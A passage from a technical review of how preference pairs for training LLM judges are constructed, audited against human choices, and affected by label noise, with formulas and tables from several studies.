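The errors that don't cancel can do harm if they resemble the student's, but random errors rarely resemble each other when there are many dimensions. For a student at 80%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs at 70% and 60% would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. In the proof, however, the teachers are drawn at random. Real language models learn from overlapping text, so their errors are more likely to be related to the student's.

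Ranking a larger model's answers above a smaller model's may reward the wrong behavior on safety. Across three tests of jailbreaking (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Qwen 3B resisted in 57.6% of cases and the smaller Qwen 1.5B in 71.1%. Training a policy to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered its resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%, below the 79.1% reached with the original Tülu 3 pairs. Geng and colleagues conjecture that the policy learned the larger model's weakness along with its strengths.

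That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 1B (80.5% against 74.4%), and the policy trained on that pair still fell to 82.0%. The paper attributes the general decline to the Tülu 3 prompts. The risk for a judge is that all answers from the model that is better on average are labelled better, even on tasks where that model is worse. A judge trained on the Qwen pairs might learn to favour the answer that gives in to a jailbreak.

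### Later use and a less favourable test

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models from the Allen Institute, describes a preference-tuning stage based on delta learning. Fine-tuning on the available answers no longer improved the model, so the developers paired them with even worse ones to increase the difference in quality. Several of the researchers behind the delta learning hypothesis work at the same institute, so this is not independent confirmation. Like the original experiments, this stage trained a policy rather than a judge.

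*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026) reports less encouraging results. Pairs from a single combination of models improved benchmark scores less than a ready-made preference set designed for a 1B version of OLMo 2. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the ready-made set raised the average over seven benchmarks by 3.18 points. Pairs from five model combinations raised it by 0.55 on average, and the best of the five, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, raised it by 1.32. Gemma 2 2B gained 3.83 points from the ready-made set and 1.64 from pairs produced by Qwen3 4B and 0.6B.

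A wider size gap between the two models did not reliably help. For Qwen2-1.5B, ranking Qwen3 32B's answers above Qwen3 0.6B's gained 0.17 points, and ranking Qwen3 4B's above 0.6B's gained 0.15. The researchers also trained the model that the ready-made set was designed for, and concluded that the set's advantage did not come only from suiting that model. They attribute the weaker results of the size-ranked pairs to biases from using a single pair of models.

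These policies were much smaller than the 8B model that Geng and colleagues trained, so both sets of results can be right. Still, a developer of judges might benefit from drawing pairs from several model families. ALMoST used three model sizes and two kinds of prompt, but every answer came from LLaMA.

### Best and worst of many answers

Some methods also use answers that models wrote in the ordinary way, but decide the label after reading the text.

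Pace and colleagues' West-of-N method draws all 64 answers from the same policy, so their source doesn't indicate which is better. The label depends entirely on the preference model that picks the best and the worst, so it is a form of AI feedback.

Taking the extremes makes the label more reliable than it would be for two random answers. Pace and colleagues assume that the preference model's estimate of the probability that one answer beats another is never off by more than $\epsilon$. As the number of samples grows, the chosen answer is then truly better with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. The reasoning is short:

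1. A large enough pool contains a pair whose order is practically certain, and the preference model gives that pair a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$.
2. The selected pair has the highest estimate in the pool, so its estimate is at least $1-\epsilon$ too.
3. Its true probability can be lower than the estimate by at most another $\epsilon$.

If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, at least 80% of the labels should be right. This guarantee requires a limit on the error for every pair, not just on average. Choosing the highest score out of 64 tends to pick answers the preference model overrates, so a model that is usually accurate but badly wrong about one kind of answer could select that kind repeatedly.

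Pace and colleagues trained a preference model on half of a human-labelled set, used it to select pairs, and trained a new reward model on the selected pairs and the human-labelled data. Its accuracy at predicting human choices rose by up to about 2.3%, whereas doubling the amount of human data typically adds about 1%. The gain was larger when the first preference model was better. Dropping low-confidence pairs helped, as did dropping answers that the policy was unlikely to write.

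### Answers that a program can check

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes making pairs by checking answers against a known solution. Several intermediate versions of the model answered mathematics problems from the GSM8K and MATH datasets, and NVIDIA paired correct answers with incorrect ones. For instructions about form, such as "Your response should have three paragraphs", a short Python program checked whether the answer complied.

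A label based on correctness doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. If a small model solves a problem and a large one fails, the small model's answer is labeled better, while ranking by source would get the pair wrong. The pairs can also be hard to judge. NVIDIA made some of them from several attempts by its single best model, so the capability gap is zero and, by the formula, a label based on source has only a 50% chance of being right.

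The procedure yields a pair only when some attempts succeed and others fail, so it excludes problems that are too easy or too hard. The check also covers only what the program measures. An answer with a faulty argument can pass if it reaches the right number, and an essay with no substance can pass if it has three paragraphs.

For requests without an answer key, NVIDIA first had a language model compare two answers in both orders and kept the pair if both verdicts agreed. It later switched to a reward model trained on 10,000 human-labelled examples from HelpSteer2, which was 87% accurate on RewardBench's harder chat category, compared with 54% for the language model. NVIDIA used the checked and scored pairs to train the policy, so the report has no direct evidence of what a judge would learn from checked pairs.

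### Comparing the probabilities of a strong and a weak model

A strong and a weak model can also label answers that neither of them wrote. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, calculate how probable an answer is under each model and use the logarithm of the ratio as a score. If the strong model gives the answer probability $P_s$ and the weak model gives it $P_w$, the score is

$$\log \frac{P_s}{P_w}$$

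The higher-scoring of two answers counts as preferred. Suppose the strong model gives one answer four times the probability that the weak model does, and gives another answer half the weak model's probability. The scores are the natural logs of these ratios, 1.39 and −0.69, so the first answer is preferred. This holds even if the strong model gives the second answer a higher probability, because common phrases are probable under both models and cancel in the ratio.

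The score resembles the check in DLMA, but it compares the probabilities of two models instead of one model's probabilities under two prompts. DLMA's check was no better than chance on answers that the model had not written. The ratio of the two models' probabilities did much better on RewardBench, whose answers come from many sources, although the two tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

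Xu and colleagues tried 221 combinations of models from the Llama and Mistral families. They used the ArenaHard benchmark to measure the gap in chat quality between the two models, and RewardBench to measure the accuracy of the score. Accuracy tended to rise with the gap and fell to about 50% when the gap was close to zero. ALMoST needs a gap for the same reason, but between the model setups that produce the two answers.

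One of their own tables shows exceptions to the pattern. They built three scores from a Mistral base model, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a version further trained with DPO.

| Strong model | Weak model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO version | Fine-tuned version | 77.2% |
| DPO version | Base model | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuned version | Base model | 67.0% |

The widest gap, between the DPO version and the base model, did not give the best score. The two models in the best combination differ only in their preference training, so the ratio may isolate what that training added. The base model also differs from the DPO version in many other ways, such as whether it writes like an assistant.

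With prompts that described a good answer in each domain, the best combination reached 82.6%. Another model, Mixtral, chose the prompt for each question. When Xu and colleagues asked the DPO version to pick the better answer directly, it scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. So the 7B model's probabilities carried information about quality even though it could not pick the better answer when asked directly. Similarly, a small LLaMA model could write a better and a worse reply without being able to tell which was which.

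## How often the constructed label matches what people prefer

A constructed label is faithful if people who compare the two answers also prefer the one labelled better. A developer can measure this as an agreement rate by drawing a random sample of $N$ pairs, showing people the instruction and both answers in random order without the label, and counting the matches. If $\ell_i$ is the answer that the label favours in pair $i$ and $h_i$ is the answer that people choose, then

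$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\ell_i = h_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the true rate is about 75%, a sample of 150 pairs has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and a sample of 400 has about four.

The result also depends on whether $h_i$ is one person's choice or the majority choice of several people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, when labeling texts, models agreed more with the majority vote of three people than with individuals. The difference averaged 0.08 in Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two studies with equally good constructed labels can therefore report different match rates.

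### Two numbers often reported instead

Many studies check their labels against another model, which is inexpensive, but the result depends on the model used. For the same RLCD-style labels in *PopAlign*, agreement differed by 19 points between two checking models.

Other studies report only how well the trained judge does on a benchmark. The Self-Taught Evaluator gained far more on RewardBench than on the human votes of MT-Bench, and Wang and colleagues report a gain in between, from 65.5% to 71.0%, on the human-rated pairs of HelpSteer2. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the labels, because a judge can become more accurate than its labels if the label errors are random, and it can score well on a benchmark whose pairs resemble its training data.

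Wang and colleagues also trained the same model on HelpSteer2's human-labelled pairs, and it scored 85.6 on RewardBench, compared with 88.3 when trained on constructed pairs. The two training sets had different instructions and answers, so the higher score doesn't mean the constructed labels were more accurate than the human ones.

### From the label to GPT-4o to people

Geng and colleagues labelled a 3B model's answers as better than a 1.5B model's, and found that GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels. For context, they added that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. That estimate comes from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a set of tools for simulating human feedback with language models. Together, the two figures leave a wide range for how often the labels match people's preferences.

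For every 1,000 pairs, GPT-4o disagrees with the label on 195 and, if the older estimate applies to it, with people on 350. Each pair has only two answers, so the label matches people's preference whenever GPT-4o agrees with both or disagrees with both.

- In the best case, all 195 disagreements with the label fall among the 350 disagreements with people. The label then matches people on 195 + 650 = 845 pairs, or 84.5%.
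- In the worst case, the two groups don't overlap. The label differs from people on 195 + 350 = 545 pairs and matches them on 455, or 45.5%, which is worse than guessing.
- If the errors are independent, the groups overlap on about 68 pairs, and GPT-4o agrees with both the label and people on about 523. The label matches people about 59% of the time.

In general, if the checking model agrees with the label at rate $a$ and with people at rate $b$, the faithfulness $F$ lies within

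$$|a + b - 1| \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

and independence gives $F = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$.

The 59% is not an estimate of the true rate, because the two figures are for different models and almost certainly different pairs. Each human preference pair in AlpacaFarm was two answers sampled from the same 7B model, so the two answers were equal in quality on average. The 3B and 1.5B models differ in average quality, which should make GPT-4o's choices easier and closer to people's. Dubois and colleagues reported that a person outside the reference group matched the majority of three crowdworkers only 66% of the time. The 65% for the simulated annotators therefore reflects the difficulty of the pairs as much as the models.

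The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since some pairs are clearer than others to everyone. Suppose half the pairs are clear, and on those GPT-4o matches the label 95% of the time and matches people 80% of the time. On the other half, it matches the label 66% of the time and matches people 50% of the time. The averages are still 80.5% and 65%, but the label now matches people on 63.5% of the pairs, even if errors are independent within each half.

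A checking model that matched people's choices more often would narrow the range. In *PanicToCalm* (2025), a study of counselling for panic attacks, GPT-4o's choice matched the majority of three experts on 88% of 50 pairs. With that figure in place of 65%, the range would be 68.5% to 92.5%. But counselling replies are a narrow domain, and finding the rate for Geng and colleagues' pairs would require showing a sample of them to people.

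### Audits by people

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, ran such an audit on pairs made with contrasting prompts. They built the pairs to test models that evaluate customer-service agents, not to train a judge. Each pair is two conversations between a simulated customer and an agent about the same task, such as rebooking a flight. A language model wrote the agent an extra instruction to perform well, acceptably or badly on one criterion (friendliness, clarity or solving the customer's problem). The conversation whose agent was told to perform better got the better label.

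Three people compared the two conversations in each of 150 pairs without seeing the instructions. The constructed label matched their majority choice in 73.3% of the pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 80%. The rate was 90% for friendliness, 68% for solving the problem and 62% for clarity, with 50 pairs each. A model can easily sound cold when told to, and people notice. Clarity seems to be harder for a model to control, for people to judge, or both.

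Chang and colleagues then tried two small models as filters, each of which could discard a pair if it disagreed with the label. The first discarded 36 pairs, 22 with wrong labels and 14 with labels that matched the human majority. The second discarded ten more, eight of which had the right label. Of the 104 pairs left, 84.6% had labels that matched the human majority.

The first filter was clearly worth using, but most of the pairs the second one discarded were good. Even with both filters, 16 of the original 40 wrong labels got through. As far as Chang and colleagues could tell, the filters did not simply keep the easy pairs. People rated their confidence from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.49 both for the pairs the first filter kept and for those it discarded.

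For the pairs about solving the problem, a program separately checked the outcome of each conversation, including changes to the customer database. Of the 329 such pairs left after filtering the full dataset, the better-instructed agent scored higher than the other agent in 49, lower in 9, and the same in 271. The instruction to do badly usually made no difference the program could detect, perhaps because these small agents failed most tasks anyway.

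The raters were engineers, researchers and interns at the company where Chang and colleagues work, and they compared whole conversations. The figures may not hold for single answers or other groups of people.

Two other audits report higher rates for labels with a narrower meaning. In the scenarios in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026), each option is meant to express one side of a conflict between values. The label names the value an option expresses and doesn't rank the options. Annotators judged about 98% of the labels correct in a sample of 200 scenarios, but they saw the label and only had to confirm it, which is easier than choosing without seeing it.

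*PairPref* (2026) is a benchmark of when a model should use what it remembers about a user's preferences. Two annotators both confirmed the original label in 180 of 200 pairs and both chose the opposite label in 16. All 16 reversals were among the 107 pairs in which the researchers had rewritten the described situation before the audit, without changing the replies. The other 93 pairs all kept their original labels. Editing the context can reverse a label just as editing an answer can, so a developer who repairs pairs by hand needs to check the labels again.

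For the other constructions, the evidence is less direct:

- For altered instructions, the closest thing to an audit is the expert check of LLMBar, whose hand-corrected pairs differ from raw training data such as the Self-Taught Evaluator's.
- For edited answers, Shen and colleagues checked RMBoost's labels with AI feedback.
- For rankings by model or setup, Geng and colleagues and Kim and colleagues relied on GPT models to compare the answers.

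RLCD also used a model to check its labels, though one trained on human preferences, and the two agreed 60% to 74% of the time with the larger generator. Having people check any of these sets would be cheap. Chang and colleagues needed only 450 choices from six people, each paid $50.

### How often people agree with each other

A faithfulness of 73% looks poor beside 100%, but people don't agree with each other 100% of the time either.

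| Material | What was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service conversations, Chang and colleagues, 2026 | Two raters, averaged over all rater pairs | 67.6% |
| Answers to general instructions, Dubois and colleagues, 2023 | One crowdworker and the majority of three | 66% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, an estimate from 2020 | Agreement among annotators | 73–77% |
| LLMBar, where one answer objectively fails the instruction, 2023 | Expert annotators | 94% |

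Lee and colleagues cite the 2020 estimate as a comparison for their AI feedback. With their best prompts, the AI matched human choices on 78.0% of the summary pairs, 69.1% of the helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of the harmlessness pairs. The summary figure is not strictly comparable to the human one because they kept only the pairs on which the annotators were confident.

The rate at which people agree sets a ceiling on faithfulness, but the ceiling is not the agreement rate itself. Suppose each rater has the same chance $p$ of picking the answer that most people would pick. Two raters then agree with probability

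$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For the 67.6% in the customer-service audit, $p$ is about 0.80. A perfect label, one that always names the answer most people would pick, would match a single rater 80% of the time and the majority of three raters 89% of the time, because a majority errs less often than an individual. On this assumption, the filtered labels score about four points below a perfect label and the unfiltered ones about sixteen points below.

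The ceiling is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in some of the pairs. Suppose everyone agrees on 35% of the pairs, and opinion is evenly divided on the other 65%. Two raters still agree about 67.6% of the time, but even the best label matches the majority of three on only about 67.6% of the pairs, since the majority goes against it by chance on half of the divided ones. The same agreement rate among people is therefore compatible with a ceiling of 68% or 89%.

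### Clear pairs and close pairs

Close pairs can teach a judge more than clear ones, but their labels are wrong more often.

The loss function for fitting scores makes this trade-off concrete. Suppose a reward model currently gives the better answer a probability $s$ of winning, and the label is right with probability $q$. A correct label pushes the scores apart with strength $1-s$, and a wrong one pushes them together with strength $s$. The average push is

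$$q(1-s) - (1-q)s = q - s$$

so the pair widens the gap, on average, only if the label is more reliable than the model is confident. A clear pair with $q = 0.98$ gives a push of 0.03 to a model that is already 95% confident. A close pair with $q = 0.64$ gives 0.14 to a model that is at 50%. Once the model's confidence on such pairs reaches 70%, however, the close pair gives −0.06 and starts to undo what the model has learned.

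The customer-service pairs also show how label accuracy varies with distance. The last column gives the average accuracy of 25 language models. Each model scored every conversation separately and was counted as right if it gave the higher score to the conversation labelled as better.

| Quality levels requested | Label matches people, all audited pairs | Same, after both filters | Models' accuracy on the full dataset |
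|---|---|---|---|
| Bad and good | 80% (37 of 46) | 92% (33 of 36) | 73.6% |
| Acceptable and good | 75% (38 of 51) | 87% (26 of 30) | 63.4% |
| Bad and acceptable | 66% (35 of 53) | 76% (29 of 38) | 73.2% |

As expected, the labels are most accurate for the widest contrast, between bad and good conversations. The models had the most difficulty separating acceptable conversations from good ones, yet people agreed with the labels on those pairs more often than on pairs of bad and acceptable conversations. If this holds up, some constructed pairs are both difficult and fairly well labelled, and these would be the most useful for training. The samples are small enough that chance could explain the differences in the human columns.

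Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) support the case for clear pairs in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. They trained a small model on some of the human labels in HH-RLHF, had it label the remaining pairs, and used the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair as its confidence. Policies trained on only the most confident 30% of these labels did better than those trained on human labels for all the remaining pairs.

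Afzali and colleagues also tried keeping every pair and multiplying its loss by a weight, where $\Delta$ is the score gap:

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(\Delta) - 0.5\big)$$

A gap of 0 gives a weight of 0, a gap of 1 gives 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. Close pairs still count, but a doubtful label has little effect.

This result is only indirect evidence about judges trained on constructed pairs, because the feedback came from an AI and the trained models were policies. Afzali and colleagues also used another reward model for scoring and ran each setting once. Confidence can also be misplaced, since a small model that has learned to favour long answers will be most confident where the lengths differ most.

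Two experiments described earlier varied the distance between the paired responses, but both trained policies rather than judges. Geng and colleagues' policies stopped improving beyond a moderate gap, and those of Xu and colleagues seemed to gain slightly from closer pairs. A judge often has to choose between two good answers from the same strong model, and clear pairs include few examples of that choice.

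Close pairs are hard for AI feedback too, and people often reach no consensus on them. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people compared 100 pairs of grammar corrections that three language-model judges had already compared. When the judges were unanimous, people reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs, and that consensus matched the judges' choice 77.4% of the time. When the judges split two to one, people reached a consensus on only 38%, and it matched the majority's choice 57.9% of the time.

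### When people disagree

If half of a population prefers one answer and half prefers the other, neither is known to be better, however the pair is constructed. The label then records only how the developer made the answers.

Disagreement of this kind seems to be common. In the customer-service audit, the three raters were unanimous on only 51% of the pairs. Even when two raters both said they were certain, they picked different conversations in 39 of 176 comparisons (22%). The raters had the same written definition of the criterion, so they either applied it differently or noticed different things.

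Still, people must have leaned towards one conversation on many of the pairs where individuals disagreed, and the label tended to match that preference. The raters agreed with each other hardly more often on the filtered pairs than on all of them (Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.38, or from about 68% to 69% agreement). If opinion on every pair were either unanimous or evenly divided, no label could match the majority on much more than 69% of the filtered pairs. The constructed label matched it on 84.6%, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 76%.

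The objection also matters less for some constructions than for others. An inserted error is still an error even when readers miss it, so comparing its label with their votes would understate the label's quality. A fairer audit would show people the error, or give them time to look for it, before they choose. When the worse response is an off-target answer, the label is correct as long as the instruction has only one sensible reading.

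Labels from contrasting prompts or rankings by model size have no such standard. They rest on a general idea of quality, so when people differ over how much detail or warmth they want, a label favours one group's taste. Human labels have this problem too, and the choice of annotators can hide it. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time, so the annotators were selected for sharing the researchers' taste.

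Votes from many people can show that they disagree. If 60% prefer one answer, a reward model trained on their votes will learn a score gap of about 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. A constructed label always favors the same answer, so training on it widens the gap without limit. Unless the developer knows which group the judge is meant to imitate, it is better to drop a pair people disagree on or label it a tie.

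## What wrong labels do to a judge in training

In the customer-service audit, about a quarter of the constructed labels did not match the choice of most raters. A judge trained on such labels could be more accurate than the labels, or much less accurate on some kinds of question, depending on which pairs are labeled wrongly.

### Errors spread evenly

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and each label then flips with probability $e$, whatever the pair contains. The data favour A if people prefer A and the label stays as it is, or if people prefer B and the label flips. The probability that the data favour A is therefore

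$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, show that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss settles on $p'$ instead of $p$. Subtracting one half from each side gives

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Randomly flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels moves the reward model's learned probability closer to 50%. As long as $e$ is below one half, the model still prefers the right answer, but with less confidence. At one half the labels carry no information, and above that the model learns the reverse of what people prefer.

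For example, if $p$ is 0.95 and a fifth of the labels flip, the model learns a probability of 0.77. The gap between its scores is the log odds, so it falls from 2.94 to 1.21.

| Flip rate | Learned probability, if the true one is 0.95 | Score gap | Labels needed, relative to clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 6.3 |
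| 40% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.55 | 0.18 | 100 |

The last column estimates how many noisy labels give as much information as one clean label about which response in a close pair is better. This number grows with the flip rate $e$ as $1/(1-2e)^2$, so a large training set can make up for a flip rate of 20%, but few are large enough to make up for 45%.

A judge that writes out a verdict learns roughly the same probabilities. If it gives the better answer a probability of 0.77, a single sampled verdict is wrong 23% of the time, while the majority of 15 independent verdicts would be right 99% of the time. Voting helped the Self-Taught Evaluator much less. Wang and colleagues report that taking the majority of 32 judgements raised its RewardBench score from 88.3 to 88.7 and its agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 78.9% to 79.5%. Most of its remaining mistakes were therefore on pairs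 it usually got wrong, which voting can't correct.

The formula uses one flip rate for both directions, but in ordinary classification the two rates can differ. For example, annotators may mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that for preference pairs, unequal rates reduce to a single rate, because swapping the two answers also swaps the label. The proof doesn't cover flip rates that depend on the question.

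### Errors gathered in one kind of question

If flip rates depend on the question, the formula still holds for each kind of question with its own $e$. When the true probability is 0.95, the judge learns 0.77 at a flip rate of 20% but 0.23 at 80%. At 80% it therefore favors the wrong answer, and more data of the same kind reinforces the error.

Ranking answers by model size could teach a judge to prefer long answers even when a short one is better. Asked how many days there are in a leap year, a small model might answer "366", while a larger one might add three paragraphs on the Gregorian calendar. Most people who ask that question probably want the short answer, but the long one would be labelled as better.

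Suppose a training set has 1,000 pairs, and 200 of them are simple questions of this sort. On 160 of these the smaller model's short answer is better, so the label is wrong. Among the other 800 pairs, 40 labels are wrong at random. The overall error rate is 20%, the same as in the earlier example, but it is 80% on the simple questions and 5% elsewhere.

A judge that can recognise simple questions will learn to prefer the long answer on them, because their labels always favour the larger model. It can learn the true preference on all other questions. Its verdicts then match the true preference on 40 of the simple pairs and all 800 of the others, which is 840 pairs, or 84%.

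The developer may not notice. If the test pairs come from the same procedure as the training pairs, this judge matches the constructed labels on 200 + 760 = 960 of every 1,000 pairs, or 96%, while a perfect judge would match only 80%.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, ran an experiment close to this case. They used a formula based on features such as the length of the answers to decide which labels to flip, so the errors fell on recognisable kinds of pair. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model with DPO. This trains a policy, but comparing its probabilities before and after training gives each answer a score, much as a reward model does. On HH_Golden, a dataset in which the two answers differ widely in quality, the scores picked the better answer this often:

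| Labels flipped | Accuracy on clean test pairs | If the model learned every flipped kind of pair backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 90% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 80% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 70% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 60% |

The judge's accuracy fell by almost one percentage point for each percentage point of labels flipped, as it would if the judge had learned the wrong rule wherever labels were flipped. The policy's answers deteriorated at much lower flip rates. With only 10% of labels flipped, its win rate against the starting model fell from 87% to 34%.

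### Experiments with random flips

Reward models lose far less accuracy when the flips are random. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets and flipped 30% of the labels. The models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy. As the flip rate rose, their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, which matches the formula.

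These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that starts at 65% accuracy and keeps 79% of it ends at 51%. The lowest figure came from a 7B model trained on HH-RLHF, whose human labels are already noisy.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a 2026 paper on graded ratings, an 8B reward model scored 84.3% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2. It scored 75.7% when half the training labels were replaced with arbitrary ones, and 53.2% when all of them were. About half of the arbitrary labels would be right by chance, so replacing half the labels flips roughly 25% of them.

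A judge's score gaps can also shrink a lot while its accuracy barely changes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on them, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. At a 10% flip rate, the smaller model's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 points. But its average score gap halved at a flip rate of about 16%, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Under the formula, the gap halves at 25% for close pairs and at 15% for a pair with a true probability of 0.95.

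To see whether smaller gaps matter, Wu used each corrupted reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers and scored the choices with the uncorrupted model. The benefit of choosing shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Each corrupted model's scores for its own choices still rose with the number of answers, so a developer looking only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

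The most detailed early experiment on policies is in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels, and Gao and colleagues corrupted a chosen share of them before training a 770-million-parameter model with DPO. They measured how often the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's on summaries and dialogue.

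Below a flip rate of 30%, raising the rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% but did harm at 50%. This fits the label counts in the first table, where the number of extra labels needed for each increase in the flip rate grows steeply near 50%.

Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of label noise, which did similar harm at the same noise rate. One flipped labels at random, and the other two flipped them more often when the answers were close in quality. Wu, however, found a large difference between random flips and flips of close pairs. When 30% of the labels were flipped at random, the smaller reward model disagreed with the uncorrupted one on about 20% of test pairs. When the flipped labels were those of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, it disagreed on 40%.

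The two results can both be right. In Gao and colleagues' noise, the chance of a wrong label rises as the gap between two responses shrinks, but never exceeds 50%. Wu reversed the label on every close pair. The formula doesn't explain, however, why reversing the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps did little more harm than random flips (23%). Wu argues that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs.

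### Fifteen chances to match the label

The Self-Taught Evaluator's filter, with which Wang and colleagues kept a pair if any of 15 judgements reached its label, should remove some wrong labels before training. If a single judgement matches the label with probability $r$, the pair survives with probability

$$1 - (1-r)^{15}$$

The table compares this rule with a stricter one, which keeps a pair only if at least 8 of the 15 judgements match.

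| Chance that one judgement matches the label | Pair survives if any of 15 match | Pair survives if most of 15 match |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | about 0% |
| 5% | 54% | about 0% |
| 20% | 96% | 0.4% |
| 40% | over 99.9% | 21% |
| 70% | about 100% | 95% |

If the judge reaches a wrong label only one time in five, the pair still survives 96% of the time. Among 1,000 pairs with 200 wrong labels of this kind, about 193 of the wrong ones remain, along with nearly all the right ones if the judge usually agrees with them. The error rate therefore falls only from 20% to 19.4%. If the judge reaches wrong labels only 5% of the time, the error rate falls to about 12%.

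The filter removes judgements that contradict the label, which would otherwise teach the judge to write the wrong verdict. It also removes pairs for which the judge almost never reaches the labelled verdict. Some of those labels are obviously wrong, but others are correct and beyond the judge's current ability.

The train that leaves at 14:35 and takes 2 hours and 50 minutes arrives at 17:25. If the judge never does the sum and prefers the answer with 17:15 for its tidier wording, all 15 judgements disagree with the correct label and the filter removes the pair, even though it is more useful for training than the pairs the judge already gets right. A majority rule removes far more wrong labels, but it also removes most of the pairs that the judge gets right only 40% of the time.

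For each pair it keeps, the filter turns one matching judgement into a training example, whether one of the 15 judgements matched the label or all of them did. If the label is wrong, the filter selects a judgement that argues for the wrong answer, and the judge trains on it at full weight.

Repeating the process can help or hurt. An improved judge reaches random wrong labels less often, so more of them drop out of the training set in the next round. But if the wrong labels share a pattern, such as favouring long answers to simple questions, the judge learns the pattern and reaches those labels more often. The training set would then grow each round, as it would if the judge were improving.

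Reinforcement learning on the verdict acts much like a filter, though it has no separate filtering step, when training compares several judgements of the same pair with each other. If none matches the label, they all earn the same reward and the judge learns nothing from the pair. If one matches, training favours it, even when the label is wrong.

### Checking with a second model

An independent check catches wrong labels better than the judge itself does. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong, and a second model picks the wrong answer on 20% of pairs, independently of the label errors. The label and the model are then both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%. Keeping only the pairs where they agree leaves 68% of the data, about 6% of it mislabeled.

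Real label errors are correlated. In the customer-service audit, about 15% of the labels were still wrong after two filters. If the labels and the checking model both favour long answers, the filter keeps labels that wrongly prefer the longer answer and may remove labels that correctly prefer the shorter one. ALMoST's second filter had some protection against this because it learned from human votes on StackExchange.

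Taking a majority of several labels also helps only if the labels don't all make the same mistakes. If three independent labels are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time. A developer can't get this improvement by reapplying the construction rule, because it gives the same pair the same label every time.

### Losses designed for wrong labels

Another approach keeps every pair and changes the loss. Let $\Delta$ be the score gap in favour of the labelled answer, $\sigma(\Delta)$ the implied probability that this answer is better, and $\varepsilon$ the developer's guess at the fraction of labels that are flipped. Three versions are common.

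Label smoothing trains towards a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of certainty:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Robust DPO, or rDPO, subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, which in the same notation is

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

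The denominator is zero at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where nothing can be learned. The guide suggests values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.2 for human annotation, lower than the 27% disagreement in the customer-service audit.

The third version builds the flip formula into the prediction. Wang, Liu and colleagues derived it for both reward models and DPO, and apart from a constant their loss is

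$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the scores when the model already rates the truly better answer 3 points higher and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. A positive number in the last column means the loss widens the gap in favour of the better answer.

| Loss | Push from a correct label | Opposing push from a wrong label | Average, if 20% of labels are wrong |
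|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| Label smoothing | −0.15 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| rDPO | 0.38 | 1.29 | 0.05 |
| Flip formula in the prediction | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.004 |

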